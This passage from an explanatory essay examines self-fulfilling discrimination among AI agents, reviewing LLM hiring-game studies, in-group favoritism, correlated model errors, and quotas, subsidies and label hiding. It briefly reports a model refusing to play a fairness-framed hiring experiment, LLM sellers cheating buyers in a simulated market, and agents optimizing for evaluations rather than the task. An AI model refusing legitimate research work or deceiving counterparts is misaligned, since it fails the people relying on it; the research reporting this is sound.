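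A lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a model generalized less, because the index only measures sorting by ethnic group. Age and education also had no effect on success. If a model stopped sorting by ethnic group and instead sent all college graduates to one region because the first graduate it sent there had done well, it would score lower but still be relying on a false pattern.

#### Fairness instructions and a diversity bonus

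Wu and colleagues also tried three appeals to fairness. They told the model to try to be fair, described it as an assistant that values equality and fairness, or said that the people of Toma City value diversity. Each worked for some models but not for others. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play when described as an assistant that values equality and fairness.

A bonus for variety worked much better. The first hire from a group in a given job type earned an extra point, the second earned 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. With this bonus, almost all models sorted the groups into job types less than random choice would, and less than people did when offered the same bonus. The exception, Gemini, remained biased.

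The bonus is large enough to explain this. Giving all ten vacancies of one type to the same group earns 2.9 bonus points, while spreading them as evenly as possible earns 6.7. Over all four types, even hiring adds about 15 points, compared with the 36 a model can expect from successful hires. Since all the groups are equally good, spreading the jobs doesn't reduce those expected 36 points.

The new objective rewarded the models for hiring evenly, so the result shows that they can do so when rewarded, but not that they would continue once the bonus stopped or that they had come to rate the groups as equal. When each group really was best at a different type of job, the bonus reduced the number of successful hires.

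### Was the sorting a mistake?

A model in this game is told to make as many good hires as possible, but it will average 36 successes in 40 hires whichever applicants it picks. Sorting the groups therefore works as well as spreading them. The model isn't told that trying another group can't raise its expected score. The Thompson sampling program described earlier couldn't raise its expected score that way either.

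Sorting can still be unfair to the applicants, because whole groups end up as janitors and others as doctors. But to test whether the models hurt their own results by exploring too little, the game has to reward exploration.

In another version of the experiment, Wu and colleagues gave each group a 90% chance of success in one job type, 85% in another, 80% in a third and 75% in the last, with each group best at a different type. After the final round, they asked the models which group was most likely to succeed in a given job. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group 26.3% of the time, while random guessing would be right 25% of the time. They named the worst group almost as often (23.3%). Giving the models 80 rounds instead of 40, and telling them so in advance, did not help; they named the best group 26.2% of the time.

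This apparently complete failure partly reflects how hard the question was. With four groups and four job types there are 16 combinations, so 40 rounds allow only two or three tries of each. A program that tried every combination equally often and named the group with the best record would be right only about a third of the time after 40 rounds and about 39% of the time after 80, so the longer game is better evidence that the models explored badly. A model that chose a random group for each job type, kept hiring from it and then named it as the best would be right 25% of the time, which is close to the models' actual accuracy.

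However, the models had little to gain from exploring better. Random hiring would produce 33 successes in 40 rounds, and a player who knew the best group for every job from the start could expect 36. Learning which group was best for each job would take most of the game. The experiment shows that a model's opinion of the groups can be worthless after 40 or even 80 hires, but not that the model lost many successes by hiring as it did.

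In both versions, as in the human game, an applicant's chance of success is fixed, so the result is at most a kind of sampling trap. The discrimination would become self-fulfilling only if the Aima noticed that the model never hires them as doctors and stopped preparing for the job.

### Numbered workers and an AI boss

*Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, by Jingyu Guo and Yingying Xu, simulates a workplace in which the workers are language models, identified by numbers instead of names. In every episode, a program randomly assigns each worker a task, such as data scientist, manager or janitor. The worker succeeds with probability 0.8, whatever the task. The system announces the results, and the workers discuss them in pairs, in small groups and in messages to everyone. At the end, they assess one another, and another language model turns the assessments into lists of who suits which role.

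Some runs have a second phase, in which a boss agent reads the full history and then assigns the tasks. The chance of success stays at 0.8.

One of the four measures, the role stereotyping index, is the share of the highest-scoring category multiplied by the natural logarithm of the number of categories. With the four job categories in this study, it ranges from 0.35 for an even spread to 1.39 for complete concentration. The index averaged about 0.7 under random assignment and about 0.9 with a boss, which corresponds to roughly 50% and 65% in the top category. The workers also agreed more with one another when there was a boss, with a measure of shared judgments rising from 0.3–0.5 to 0.6–0.8.

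Guo and Xu see a feedback loop in which the boss turns early luck into lasting assignments. This is plausible because a worker who does well at a task once may get it again and build a record in it. But if the boss keeps giving worker 3 data science tasks, colleagues who call worker 3 a data scientist are also just describing what they have seen. The boss arrives only after a phase of random assignment, so a longer shared history may also explain some of the increase.

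The study gives no figure for how high the index would be by chance. Random tasks and random failures make some workers look better suited to some roles, so a score of 0.7 is hard to interpret without that figure.

Guo and Xu also had a language model read the records and judge whether stereotypes had formed. It found them in 98% to 100% of runs for every model family, with or without a boss. Because these rates are all close to the maximum, they can't show whether a boss makes stereotyping worse. The model's threshold for finding a stereotype may also be too low.

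The study's check for inherited bias is more convincing. The numbered workers' links to jobs evened out across runs, but when the researchers replaced the numbers with short descriptions of age, gender and appearance, clear patterns remained in the combined results. A 28-year-old man with glasses had a score of 0.52 for data scientist, although his description didn't mention skills or experience.

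Despite the paper's title, the numbered workers don't belong to groups. A false belief about worker 3 is a misjudgment of one worker's record, and it has no consequences for anyone else. For a group stereotype, several workers would have to share a visible mark, and the boss would have to hold worker 3's failures against a newcomer with the same mark. The hiring game tests this directly, because every applicant is new and the model is told only the applicant's group.

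The models in this study are also older than the newest ones in the hiring game. They include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and models from Mistral and DeepSeek. Both the boss and the workers are language models, but a worker's success rate stays at 80% however the boss treats it, so the boss's low opinion of a worker can't make that worker perform worse.

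## Do populations of AI agents meet the conditions?

The simulated market is an invention, built so that self-fulfilling discrimination is possible. For the same thing to happen among AI agents that hire, rate or trade with one another, four conditions have to hold together:

- Decision-makers can see a group label.
- Quality is costly to check, so decision-makers have a reason to use the label.
- Those they judge make a choice that affects their own quality.
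- The treatment they expect changes how much that choice is worth to them.

Many experiments show that language-model agents respond to labels. The evidence on the other conditions is thinner.

### Labels that agents respond to

An agent may know which model family its counterpart belongs to, which company developed it, or whether it is a human or a machine. Unlike blue and green, these labels can carry information about the counterpart. Two copies of the same model are so alike that an employer may learn more from the model's name than from a test. Researchers therefore have to separate the effect of the label itself from the effect of any real differences it reflects.

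In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) gave agents false labels. They put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families into games that the group wins or loses together. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader by a three-quarters majority, and each agent could tell two others how it had voted. The researchers scored how closely the clusters of agreeing agents matched the family labels, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.

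The score in this game was between 0.02 and 0.08 without labels and between 0.24 and 0.53 with true labels. When every agent was labeled with a family it didn't belong to, the clusters mostly followed the false labels (0.18 to 0.35), and meaningless color names also produced clusters. Across the cooperative tasks, visible labels lowered the success rate from 96% to 81%, although no agent had anything to gain from favoring its own family.

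Labels also affect whose mistakes a model copies. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 models questions from nine tasks, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. Without group labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. With labels, the rates were:

| Groups | Wrong answer from own group | Wrong answer from other group |
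|---|---|---|
| Blue and green, assigned arbitrarily | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |

The rise for the model's own family and the drop for humans were not statistically significant. The arbitrary colors produced the largest drop, so the models didn't need a reason to distrust the other group. But when Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering, most of these differences became too small to distinguish from chance.

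Results on whether agents discriminate against humans are mixed. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 agents into two groups and had them distribute points under rules that made one recipient's gain the other's loss. The agents favored their own group, but this favoritism disappeared when the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human. It can return if the agents doubt that their counterparts are human.

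Agents can also favor machines without seeing a label, because writing style reveals whether a person or a machine wrote the text. In Laurito, Davis and colleagues' *AI–AI bias* (2025), language models chose between a product described by a person and one described by GPT-4. They picked the one with GPT-4's description 89% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. For scientific abstracts, the figures were 78% and 61%. The human judges were only 13 research assistants, and the models are now several generations old.

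An early version of Xu, Li and Jiang's *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reported a similar preference in hiring, where language models screening resumes preferred their own writing to that of humans, with a bias of 68% to 88% across major models. This label differs from a color assigned by coin toss because applicants can change it by having the screening model rewrite their resume.

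None of these experiments contains a self-fulfilling loop. The resumes and product descriptions are fixed before anyone judges them, and an agent doesn't become less capable when the others ignore its answer.

### Favoritism learned from experience

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* separates the effect of a group label from the effect of what agents have seen. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups divided points for ten rounds. Each agent then divided ten more points between a member of its own group and a member of the other.

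When the agents couldn't keep any points themselves, the label alone led most models to favor their own group, typically by about 6 points. The gap fell to about 2 when they could keep points. In that case the ten rounds of shared history mattered more, adding roughly 3.5 to 8 points of favoritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The agents extended this favoritism to strangers with the same label.

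Three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, almost always split the points equally. Astra began every live game with equal splits, so it had no unequal splits to imitate. But when the researcher gave it an invented history in which each group had favored itself, Astra favored its own group by 5.6 points. Sonnet reacted the same way, while Opus barely favored its own group.

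For Astra and Sonnet, either equality or favoritism can sustain itself, depending on how a population starts. Either pattern is a convention about how to divide shares, since nobody's ability changes. The group label also mattered much less when agents knew something about the individual. The 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to a generous outsider than to a stingy member of their own group, while the four smallest models still favored their own group.

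*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports a similar test. In one version, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B refused to divide points between groups 23.8% of the time, but only about 2% of the time when it had been assigned a personality.

### Is an agent's quality hard to check?

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, 2026) gives three reasons why buyers struggle to judge agents that do software work: agents can optimize for the evaluation instead of the job, success at one kind of task may not carry over to another, and checks range from quick automated tests to costly expert reviews. New agents have no record. In *Anduin* (2026), a proposed reputation system for agent marketplaces, a new provider stays unrated until a buyer tries it, which is how a sampling trap begins.

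Buyers may also ignore the evidence they have. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates markets in which sellers know more than buyers about what the buyers need. The language-model sellers often cheated and got away with it, because the buyers responded mostly to prices. Reputation helped only a little. In such a market, an agent of either color would gain little from becoming better.

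Still, software is easier to test than people, because an employer can run a copy of an agent on many trial tasks before hiring it. Suppose that employers in the worked example gave every worker a second, independent test. A qualified worker would get two unclear results with probability 0.44, and an unqualified one with probability 0.16. Even if employers insisted on a clear pass, 56% of qualified blue workers would get one, so 56% of blue workers would train. Accepting two unclear results is profitable once 31% of blue workers have trained, so employers would start accepting them. The bad outcome would no longer be an equilibrium, and 84% of both groups would train.

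But the second test has to provide new evidence. An identical copy given the same task mostly produces the same result, and a developer that knows the tasks can train its model to pass them.

### Who invests?

Populations of AI agents often don't meet the conditions. If a model's weights are fixed and it carries nothing over from one job to the next, low expectations can't make it less capable. Any unequal treatment must then come from one of the other three sources, as it did with the invented stereotypes in the hiring game.

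An agent with fixed weights can still improve by keeping notes or building tools. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents searched for security flaws in software and could communicate through a forum. They built their own tools and learned to specialize in particular kinds of flaws. If buyers rarely gave one group of agents such work, that group would have less reason to build the tools.

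The developer could also be the investor. If clients seldom choose a company's models for legal work because they think the models do it poorly, the company has less reason to improve them at it, and the next version may confirm the clients' opinion. None of the experiments described here tests this.

A developer has an advantage over a single blue worker, though, because it decides for a whole group. Suppose one company owned all the blue workers in the worked example and trained 60% of them while employers were still strict. Its average payoff per worker would drop from 0.06 to 0.02. Once employers noticed and became lenient, the payoff would rise to 0.58. The company would escape the bad outcome if it could wait a little and prove that its workers had improved. It would need proof because an employer that is a simple reward learner would never notice the change after becoming strict.

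A developer pays for most of a model's training once, however many copies it then runs, so the training cost per job is lowest for developers whose models already get the most work. This advantage could widen a gap that began by chance.

### A simulated labor market for AI agents

*Strategic Self-Improvement for Competitive Agents in AI Labour Markets* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether agents invest in response to how a market treats them. On its simulated freelance platform, each agent has a hidden skill level for each of several types of work. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains a skill. Clients see only its price and its reputation, which depends on the results of past jobs.

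The setup produces adverse selection, because clients can't tell directly which agents are skilled. It also includes moral hazard, because clients see the result of a job but not how much effort the agent put in.

The language-model agents changed how much they invested in training when the rewards changed. They trained more when their pay depended on the quality of their work than when they received a flat fee. They also trained more when clients cared more about reputation, and during recessions, when there were fewer jobs and those jobs paid little. When the platform published the winning bids, the agents undercut one another and trained less.

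These results support the workers' side of the feedback. If blue agents learned that clients would ignore their improvements, we would expect them to train less. But Chiu and colleagues gave the agents no group labels, and the clients rank bids by a formula based on price and reputation, so they can't learn to treat one group differently. In the simulator, "training" raises an agent's skill score, which is much simpler than improving a real model.

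How much the agents trained also depended on their instructions. Among agents running on GPT-5, those told to think about their own skills, their rivals and their long-term plans trained about half as much as those told simply to think step by step (7% against 14%), yet earned 51% more. A researcher who adds colors to this market would have to give both color groups the same prompt, or the groups could diverge for a reason unrelated to discrimination.

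The platform also shows how an early lead can grow. One agent can do several jobs at once, so agents with good reputations can take a larger share of the work than a person could. This leaves the others fewer chances to prove themselves. Inequality was lower when there were more types of jobs, because agents could specialize. Single sellers also attracted most of the buyers in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*.

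### When many decision-makers use one model

Agents that run on the same model may make the same mistakes, whereas human employers tend to make different ones because they have different experiences. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their copy of a project the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents differ in background and not all run on the same model.

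Using different models only partly solves the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

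Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring with real resumes. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen independently. Some of these shared rejections may be justified, because accurate firms would also agree about weak applicants.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4 million real job applications to 156 employers. All the employers used the same vendor, whose algorithms score people on how they play online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. The applicants were people rather than AI agents, and the researchers didn't test whether rejection discouraged them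 from improving.

Shared errors make an accidental gap between groups more likely to last. In the earlier example, where all employers share one sample of ten workers, an unlucky sample makes every employer strict 17% of the time. If fifty equally large employers drew their own samples, at least 33 would have to draw unlucky ones in the same round to push the group below the dividing line, and the chance of that is less than one in a trillion.

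*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes that shared algorithms leave more people without work. With a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up jobless whether or not firms share an algorithm, although they may be different people. This argument doesn't apply to Coate and Loury's market, where the number of demanding jobs isn't fixed. If every employer becomes strict with blue workers, fewer people get those jobs in total.

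A shared model can also make the bad outcome easier to escape. A vendor whose model made the decisions for 36% of the market could supply the critical mass without persuading dozens of separate employers.

Researchers can also run tests on software employers that would be impossible with human ones. Bommasani and colleagues reran the vendor's algorithms as if every applicant had applied for every position, and found that each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one algorithm. A researcher could likewise rerun an AI employer's decision with only the worker's color changed. This would reveal unequal standards, but not how many blue workers would have trained if they had expected equal ones.

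## Would quotas and subsidies work on learning agents?

Governments have tried to reduce group inequality by requiring employers to hire from both groups at the same rate, or by paying them to hire from the group that does worse. Coate and Loury asked whether such a policy could be temporary. If it ends employers' low opinion of a group, the gains will last after the government drops the policy. Otherwise, the government has to keep the policy forever to preserve the gains.

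The most direct remedy would be to make employers use the same standard for both groups. Coate and Loury don't pursue this because, to enforce it, a regulator would have to see everything the employer knew about each worker. They instead study a quota that requires employers to accept the same share of each group, which a regulator can check by counting.

### How a quota changes the employer's decision

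A quota forces the employer to choose the two groups' standards together. If k is the share of workers who are green, the employer's problem is to

maximize k × profit per green worker + (1 − k) × profit per blue worker

subject to: share of green workers accepted = share of blue workers accepted

Workers decide whether to train as they did before.

A higher standard screens out more workers, but it can also lead more of them to train, and trained workers do better on the test. Coate and Loury prove that if the net effect of a higher standard is always fewer acceptances, then every equilibrium under the quota treats the groups equally. Equal acceptance rates then require equal standards, and equal standards lead to equal training. Employers would have no reason to change their standards when the quota ended.

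As a rough guide, this condition holds if the test is a weak indicator of who has trained, or if training is a poor investment for the average worker even under the standard that most encourages it. Coate and Loury warn that the quota might produce equality by lowering employers' opinion of the favored group instead of raising their opinion of the other, which would leave both groups worse off.

### The worked example under a quota

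The worked example doesn't meet the condition. Suppose 90% of workers are green, and employers are lenient with green workers and strict with blue ones. They accept 76% of green workers and 11% of blue ones, so the quota forces them to close a gap of 65 percentage points.

Accepting every blue worker with an unclear result raises the blue acceptance rate to 60%. To close the remaining gap, employers can either accept some blue workers who clearly failed or reject some green workers with unclear results. Among 1,000 workers, closing the gap by one percentage point takes one more blue acceptance or nine more green rejections. Accepting one blue worker who failed lowers employers' payoff by 1, while rejecting nine green workers with unclear results lowers it by about 2.6. Employers therefore accept blue workers who failed, and when 33% of the blue group is trained, they need to accept 40% of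 those who fail.

A trained blue worker is now certain to get the job, but an untrained one gets it 64% of the time. Training is worth only 0.36, so 36% of blue workers train. In general, if a share p is trained in one round, the share in the next is

p′ = 0.6 × 0.4 / (1 − p) = 0.24 / (1 − p)

The share rises from 33% to 36%, 37.5% and 38.4%, then levels off at 40%. Employers then accept a third of the blue workers who fail. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. Employers correctly believe that blue workers are less qualified, make it easier for them to get the job, and so weaken their reason to qualify.

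Since 40% is below the dividing line of 3/7 (about 43%), employers become strict again as soon as the quota ends, and the trained share falls back to 33%.

Equality at 60% is also an equilibrium under the quota, but it is unstable. If the blue share slips to 59%, employers have to accept a few failing blue workers, so the share drops to 58.5% and keeps falling until it reaches 40%. Without a quota, a group at 60% recovers from small drops like this. The quota would therefore make equality more fragile for agents that learn from small samples.

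The quota does give blue workers jobs. Their average payoff after training costs rises from 0.06 to 0.68. This is more than green workers' 0.58 because fewer blue workers pay for training. Employers go from earning 0.09 on each blue worker they meet to losing 0.04.

### Which conclusions depend on the numbers

A small change in the wage is enough to reverse the verdict on a temporary quota:

| Wage | Blue workers trained before the quota | Under the quota | After it ends |
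|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30% | 46% | 54% |
| 1 | 33% | 40% | 33% |
| 1.1 | 37% | 34% | 37% |

At a wage of 0.9, the quota lifts the group past 3/7, and the group then reaches the good outcome without help. At a wage of 1.1, the quota makes blue workers less qualified than before. If the wage is below 5/6, the gain from training never exceeds the average training cost of 0.5, so only equal outcomes are possible under the quota.

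The size of the groups matters even more. Coate and Loury show that an employer under a quota behaves as if someone paid it for each worker it accepted from one group and taxed it for each worker it accepted from the other. In the example, with the wage back at 1, these implied amounts are at first:

| Green share of all workers | Payment per blue hire | Tax per green hire | Where the groups end up |
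|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.11 | Green 60%, blue 40% |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.29 | Both at 60% |
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.42 | Both at 33% |

A payment of 1 cancels the loss from a bad hire, so employers accept workers who fail. With groups of equal size, the payment covers the loss of 0.18 on a blue worker with an unclear result, but not the loss on one who fails, so employers are lenient with blue workers without patronizing them, and the quota works. If green workers are only 30% of the population, the tax exceeds the 0.29 that employers earn from a green worker with an unclear result, so they become strict with green workers too. The outcome changes at green population shares of about 39% and 78%.

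Coate and Loury prove that the patronizing equilibrium can arise with a smoothly varying test, as well as with a three-result test, provided that the favored group is large enough. A researcher would normally simulate two groups of equal size, which could therefore make quotas look safer than they are for a small minority.

In Coate and Loury's model, a mild quota can also widen the skills gap if blue workers really face higher training costs and both groups already face fairly low standards. The quota puts more blue workers in the better job but reduces the share of them who train.

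Fang and Moro find that, in most of the literature, unequal outcomes remain possible even when employers meet the quota. One exception is Gu and Norman's search model, where a quota removes every unequal equilibrium. The quota forces firms to use a lower standard for the group with fewer qualified job seekers, which gives qualified members of that group more reason to wait for a high-tech job.

### Subsidies that could end

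A government or designer that pays a subsidy openly can choose the amount. In the worked example, an employer loses 0.18 on average when it accepts a blue worker with an unclear result. Paying employers slightly more than that for each blue hire makes it profitable to accept these workers, and 60% of blue workers then train. Since 60% is above the dividing line, employers continue to accept blue workers with unclear results after the payment stops.

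The subsidy has to last until enough workers have responded. If a tenth of them reconsider in each round, the trained share passes 3/7 (about 42.9%) in the fifth round. Ending the subsidy after four rounds would leave the share at 42.5%, below that threshold, and it would fall again.

The payment also has to stay below 1. Above that, employers profit from accepting everyone, so no blue worker has a reason to train. This is easy to avoid in the example, where any payment between 0.18 and 1 leads to the same standard. With a smoothly varying test, however, each increase in the payment lowers the standard further. Coate and Loury show that a large subsidy to employers can then leave them with a worse opinion of the group than they had at the start.

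They generally prefer to pay the workers. A bonus for every blue worker who gets the job makes training more attractive whatever standard employers use. Under the strict standard, a third of blue workers train at a wage of 1, so raising the share to 3/7 takes a bonus of 2/7, or about 29% of the wage. With a bonus of exactly that size, the share would approach 3/7 very slowly. With a 50% bonus and a tenth of workers reconsidering in each round, it passes 3/7 in the ninth round.

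A bonus does nothing if employers reject every blue worker, because nobody trains for a job they can't get. Coate and Loury conclude that a quota may then be the only way to make progress. In the example, a quota would raise the trained share from zero to 40%. If employers kept accepting clear passes after the quota ended, the share would settle at 33%.

The cheapest remedy is to pay workers to train. Coate and Loury rule this out because a regulator can't see how hard someone studied. If the regulator could, paying about 0.1 to each blue worker who trained would be enough in the example.

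### Tests with people

*Experimenting with Affirmative Action* (Kidd, Carlin and Pot, 2008) tested Coate and Loury's predictions in the laboratory, with people as workers and computer programs as firms. The results mostly matched the theory when it predicted that a quota would end the stereotype, but not when it predicted a patronizing equilibrium. An earlier version, *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007), attributes the mismatch to a certainty effect, people's tendency to give extra weight to certain outcomes. Under the quota, investing guaranteed the better job, and people invested more than the theory predicted.

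A standard reinforcement learner puts no extra value on certainty, so it might be more likely than people to reach the patronizing equilibrium the theory predicts, though none of these experiments tested that.

Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013), in *Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota*, used a similar design with 90 students and also removed the quota afterwards. The students all played workers from the disadvantaged group. While the quota was in force, the computerized firms updated their beliefs after each round from the share of these workers who had invested. The table gives the share investing in the last three rounds of each phase, with the theoretical prediction in brackets:

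| Predicted effect of the quota | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the stereotype | 43% (10%) | 43% (40%) | 47% (40%) |
| Helps only while it lasts | 31% (10%) | 27% (20%) | 28% (10%) |
| Makes the stereotype worse | 63% (40%) | 38% (20%) | 50% (40%) |

Feltovich and colleagues judge that investment mostly changed in the predicted directions, although people invested too much throughout. The change is clearest in the last row, where investment fell by 25 points under the quota and recovered about half of that afterwards. This is fairly good evidence that a quota can discourage investment. The evidence that a quota can encourage it is weaker, because workers in the first row were already investing far more than predicted before the quota began.

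In the simpler hiring game of Dianat and colleagues, described earlier, both sides were people. Once purple workers had fallen behind, the experimenters paid firms for each purple worker they hired, and later stopped. They ran 15 sessions with 268 participants and tried three versions of the subsidy:

| Subsidy per purple hire | Purple workers hired before | During | After | Purple workers investing during the subsidy |
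|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens for 10 rounds | 52% | 70% | 42% | 65% |
| 900 tokens for 10 rounds | 54% | 86% | 52% | 69% |
| 200 tokens for 20 rounds | 63% | 85% | 63% | 88% |

While the subsidy lasted, firms no longer significantly favored green workers. After it ended, they again hired green workers more often, at 71% to 78%. Even the payment of 900 tokens had no lasting effect, although it made hiring a purple worker the better choice whether or not that worker had invested.

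Dianat and colleagues conclude that the longer subsidy had somewhat more lasting effects, because the hiring gap was smaller after it than before. But the gap shrank because firms hired fewer green workers (71%, down from 83%), while hiring purple workers at the same rate as before.

The firms' reported beliefs barely changed when the subsidy began or ended, which helps to explain the relapse. Given those beliefs, firms in the two shorter versions would have hired purple workers less than half the time without the subsidy. In this game, an unsubsidized hire is profitable only if the worker invests with a probability of at least two thirds. Under the smallest subsidy, purple workers invested 65% of the time, just below that threshold. Under the longest, they went well above it. Theory would then predict a lasting recovery, but that didn't happen.

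The display of past choices may have slowed the change in beliefs, because it averaged over all earlier rounds, including the ten in which purple workers could never profit from investing. When the smallest subsidy ended, the display would have shown an investment rate of about 41% for purple workers, far below their recent 65%. Learners that weight all past observations equally would have the same difficulty.

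The game can't produce a patronizing equilibrium, because a worker who is sure of being hired gains most from investing. In Coate and Loury's market, such a worker gains nothing from investing, so a subsidy as generous as 900 tokens would end training.

### Gains that lasted in American workplaces

Temporary policies have had more lasting effects outside the laboratory. Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, studies a US rule that requires firms with sizable federal contracts to make a "good faith" effort to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. Firms often gain and lose contracts, so Miller could follow workplaces as they came under the rule and left it between 1978 and 2004.

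The Black share of a workplace's employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points in the five years after the workplace first came under the rule, and by another 0.8 points in the five years after the rule stopped applying. Miller finds no sign that these employers were preparing for future contracts. *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?* (Miller and Segal, 2012) reports a similar result for US police forces and other law enforcement agencies. Affirmative action imposed from outside raised Black employment there by 4.5 to 6.2 percentage points relative to national trends, and these gains did not erode in the fifteen years after it ended.

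Miller suggests that employers responded to the policy by learning to assess applicants better, for example by training recruitment staff, developing job tests or building links with schools. An employer that has paid for such improvements has little reason to discard them when the rule stops applying. Miller argues against the view that the policy broke a self-fulfilling belief, because the rule covered individual employers at different times and so hardly changed what a typical Black worker could expect to gain from training.

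The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Carmody notes in a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond that larger employers tend to screen applicants more thoroughly and also have a higher share of Black employees. Miller can't rule out that employers revised their beliefs after working with more Black employees, or that Black workers preferred to join workplaces that already had Black staff.

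The laboratory firms could not improve their screening. The policies they faced also covered every employer at once and lasted for minutes, whereas a real employer has years to learn from the people it hires. If some of the contractors had been in a sampling trap, the people they hired would have corrected their estimates and so made the gains last.

The two kinds of study also measure different things. Miller counts employees but doesn't observe how qualified they are or what employers think of them. In the worked example, a quota would greatly increase the number of blue workers with the better job while their reputation stayed poor. The field results show that a temporary policy can change hiring permanently, but not that it changed workers' investment.

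### What would carry over to learning agents

None of these studies trained reinforcement learners, so what follows is inferred from the models.

A designer who controls all the agents has options that a government lacks. The designer can rerun an employer's decisions, and so can directly require the employer to hold all groups to the same standard instead of requiring equal acceptance rates. In a simulation, the designer can also see which workers have trained and pay them for it. These advantages disappear if the agents belong to different companies. An outside regulator may then see only who got the work, as with human employers.

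Designers often add a penalty to an agent's reward to discourage unequal treatment. A penalty on the gap in acceptance rates works like the quota. If the penalty is strong enough to close the gap completely and one group is small, the agent can learn to accept members of that group who clearly fail. A fixed payment per hire avoids this if it is less than the cost of a bad hire.

Either subsidy needs some exploration by employers. An employer that has become strict must sometimes accept unclear results from blue workers to find out that doing so now earns more or, under the bonus for workers, that more of them have trained. A quota forces employers to make the hires they would learn this from.

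Employers would also struggle to learn from the smallest subsidy that works in theory. With a payment of 0.20, accepting an unclear blue result at first earns an employer only 0.02 on average, and it would take about 2,400 hires for the typical error in the employer's estimate of that average to fall to 0.02. With a payment of 0.5, the employer earns 0.32 on average, and the typical error falls to that size after eight hires.

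Removing the subsidy may affect learners differently from people. In Dianat and colleagues' study, firms kept their beliefs about purple workers separate from the payment, so they could respond as soon as it stopped. A simple reward learner stores one number that combines the two. Suppose the payment is 0.5 and stops when 40% of blue workers have trained. With a learning rate of 0.1, the employer's estimate would stay above zero for about 21 more hires on average. This delay could help, because more blue workers might train while they still face a lenient standard.

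The delay becomes a problem if the agent stops learning. With a payment of 0.5, accepting unclear results from blue workers is profitable even if only 19% of them have trained, compared with 43% for green workers. If the designer froze the agent at that point, it could keep using the lower threshold after the payment ended, much as the boat-race agents kept choosing partners by color when color no longer predicted anything. The effects of the diversity bonus that evened out language models' hiring might also outlast the bonus.

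A researcher could test most of this by starting reward learners in the unequal outcome, paying a subsidy for different lengths of time and then removing it. If the model is right, groups with a trained share above about 43% when the subsidy ends should rise to 60%, and groups below that should fall back to 33%.

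## Would hiding labels, better evidence or more exploration work

Quotas and subsidies change what employers earn from hiring blue workers. A designer can also change what employers know by hiding the workers' colors, giving employers better tests, or making them try more of the workers they would otherwise reject.

### Hiding the label

Employers who can't see color have to judge everyone by the trained share of the whole population. Suppose that in the worked example 60% of green workers and 33% of blue workers have trained when the colors disappear:

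| Blue share of the population | Trained share of the population | Standard for everyone | Where both groups end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | Lenient | 60% |
| 50% | 47% | Lenient | 60% |
| 70% | 41% | Strict | 33% |

The groups always end up equal, because they have the same training costs and face the same standard. But if blue workers make up more than about 64% of the population, the pooled share is below the dividing line of 3/7. Green workers' average payoff then drops from 0.58 to 0.06, and blue workers gain nothing.

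In this example, hiding the label works in every case where the quota did. When blue workers are a small minority, the quota led to a patronizing equilibrium. Hiding the label works in that case too, because an employer that can't see color can't lower its standard for one group.

Hiding color from the start also prevents chance from separating the groups. In the earlier case where employers judge each color by ten workers, at least one group falls below the line in 30% of rounds. If employers instead judge everyone by the same 20 workers, both groups fall below it together in 6% of rounds.

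Employers could be shown the colors again once more than 3/7 of blue workers have trained, which takes five rounds, as it did under the subsidy. But a simple reward learner might immediately return to its earlier behavior, because while the colors were hidden it updated its estimate for "unclear result" and left the one for "blue, unclear result" at −0.18. The designer would also have to erase the old estimates.

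### Hiding evidence about individuals

Removing the wrong information can make employers rely more on group labels. "Ban the box" policies in the United States stop employers from asking about criminal convictions on job applications, although they can still check later. Supporters hoped the policies would help Black men, who are more likely to have a record.

For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box policies took effect. The applicants had distinctly Black or white names, and some had a felony conviction. At companies that had asked about convictions, white applicants at first received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. After these companies removed the question, the gap grew to 43%.

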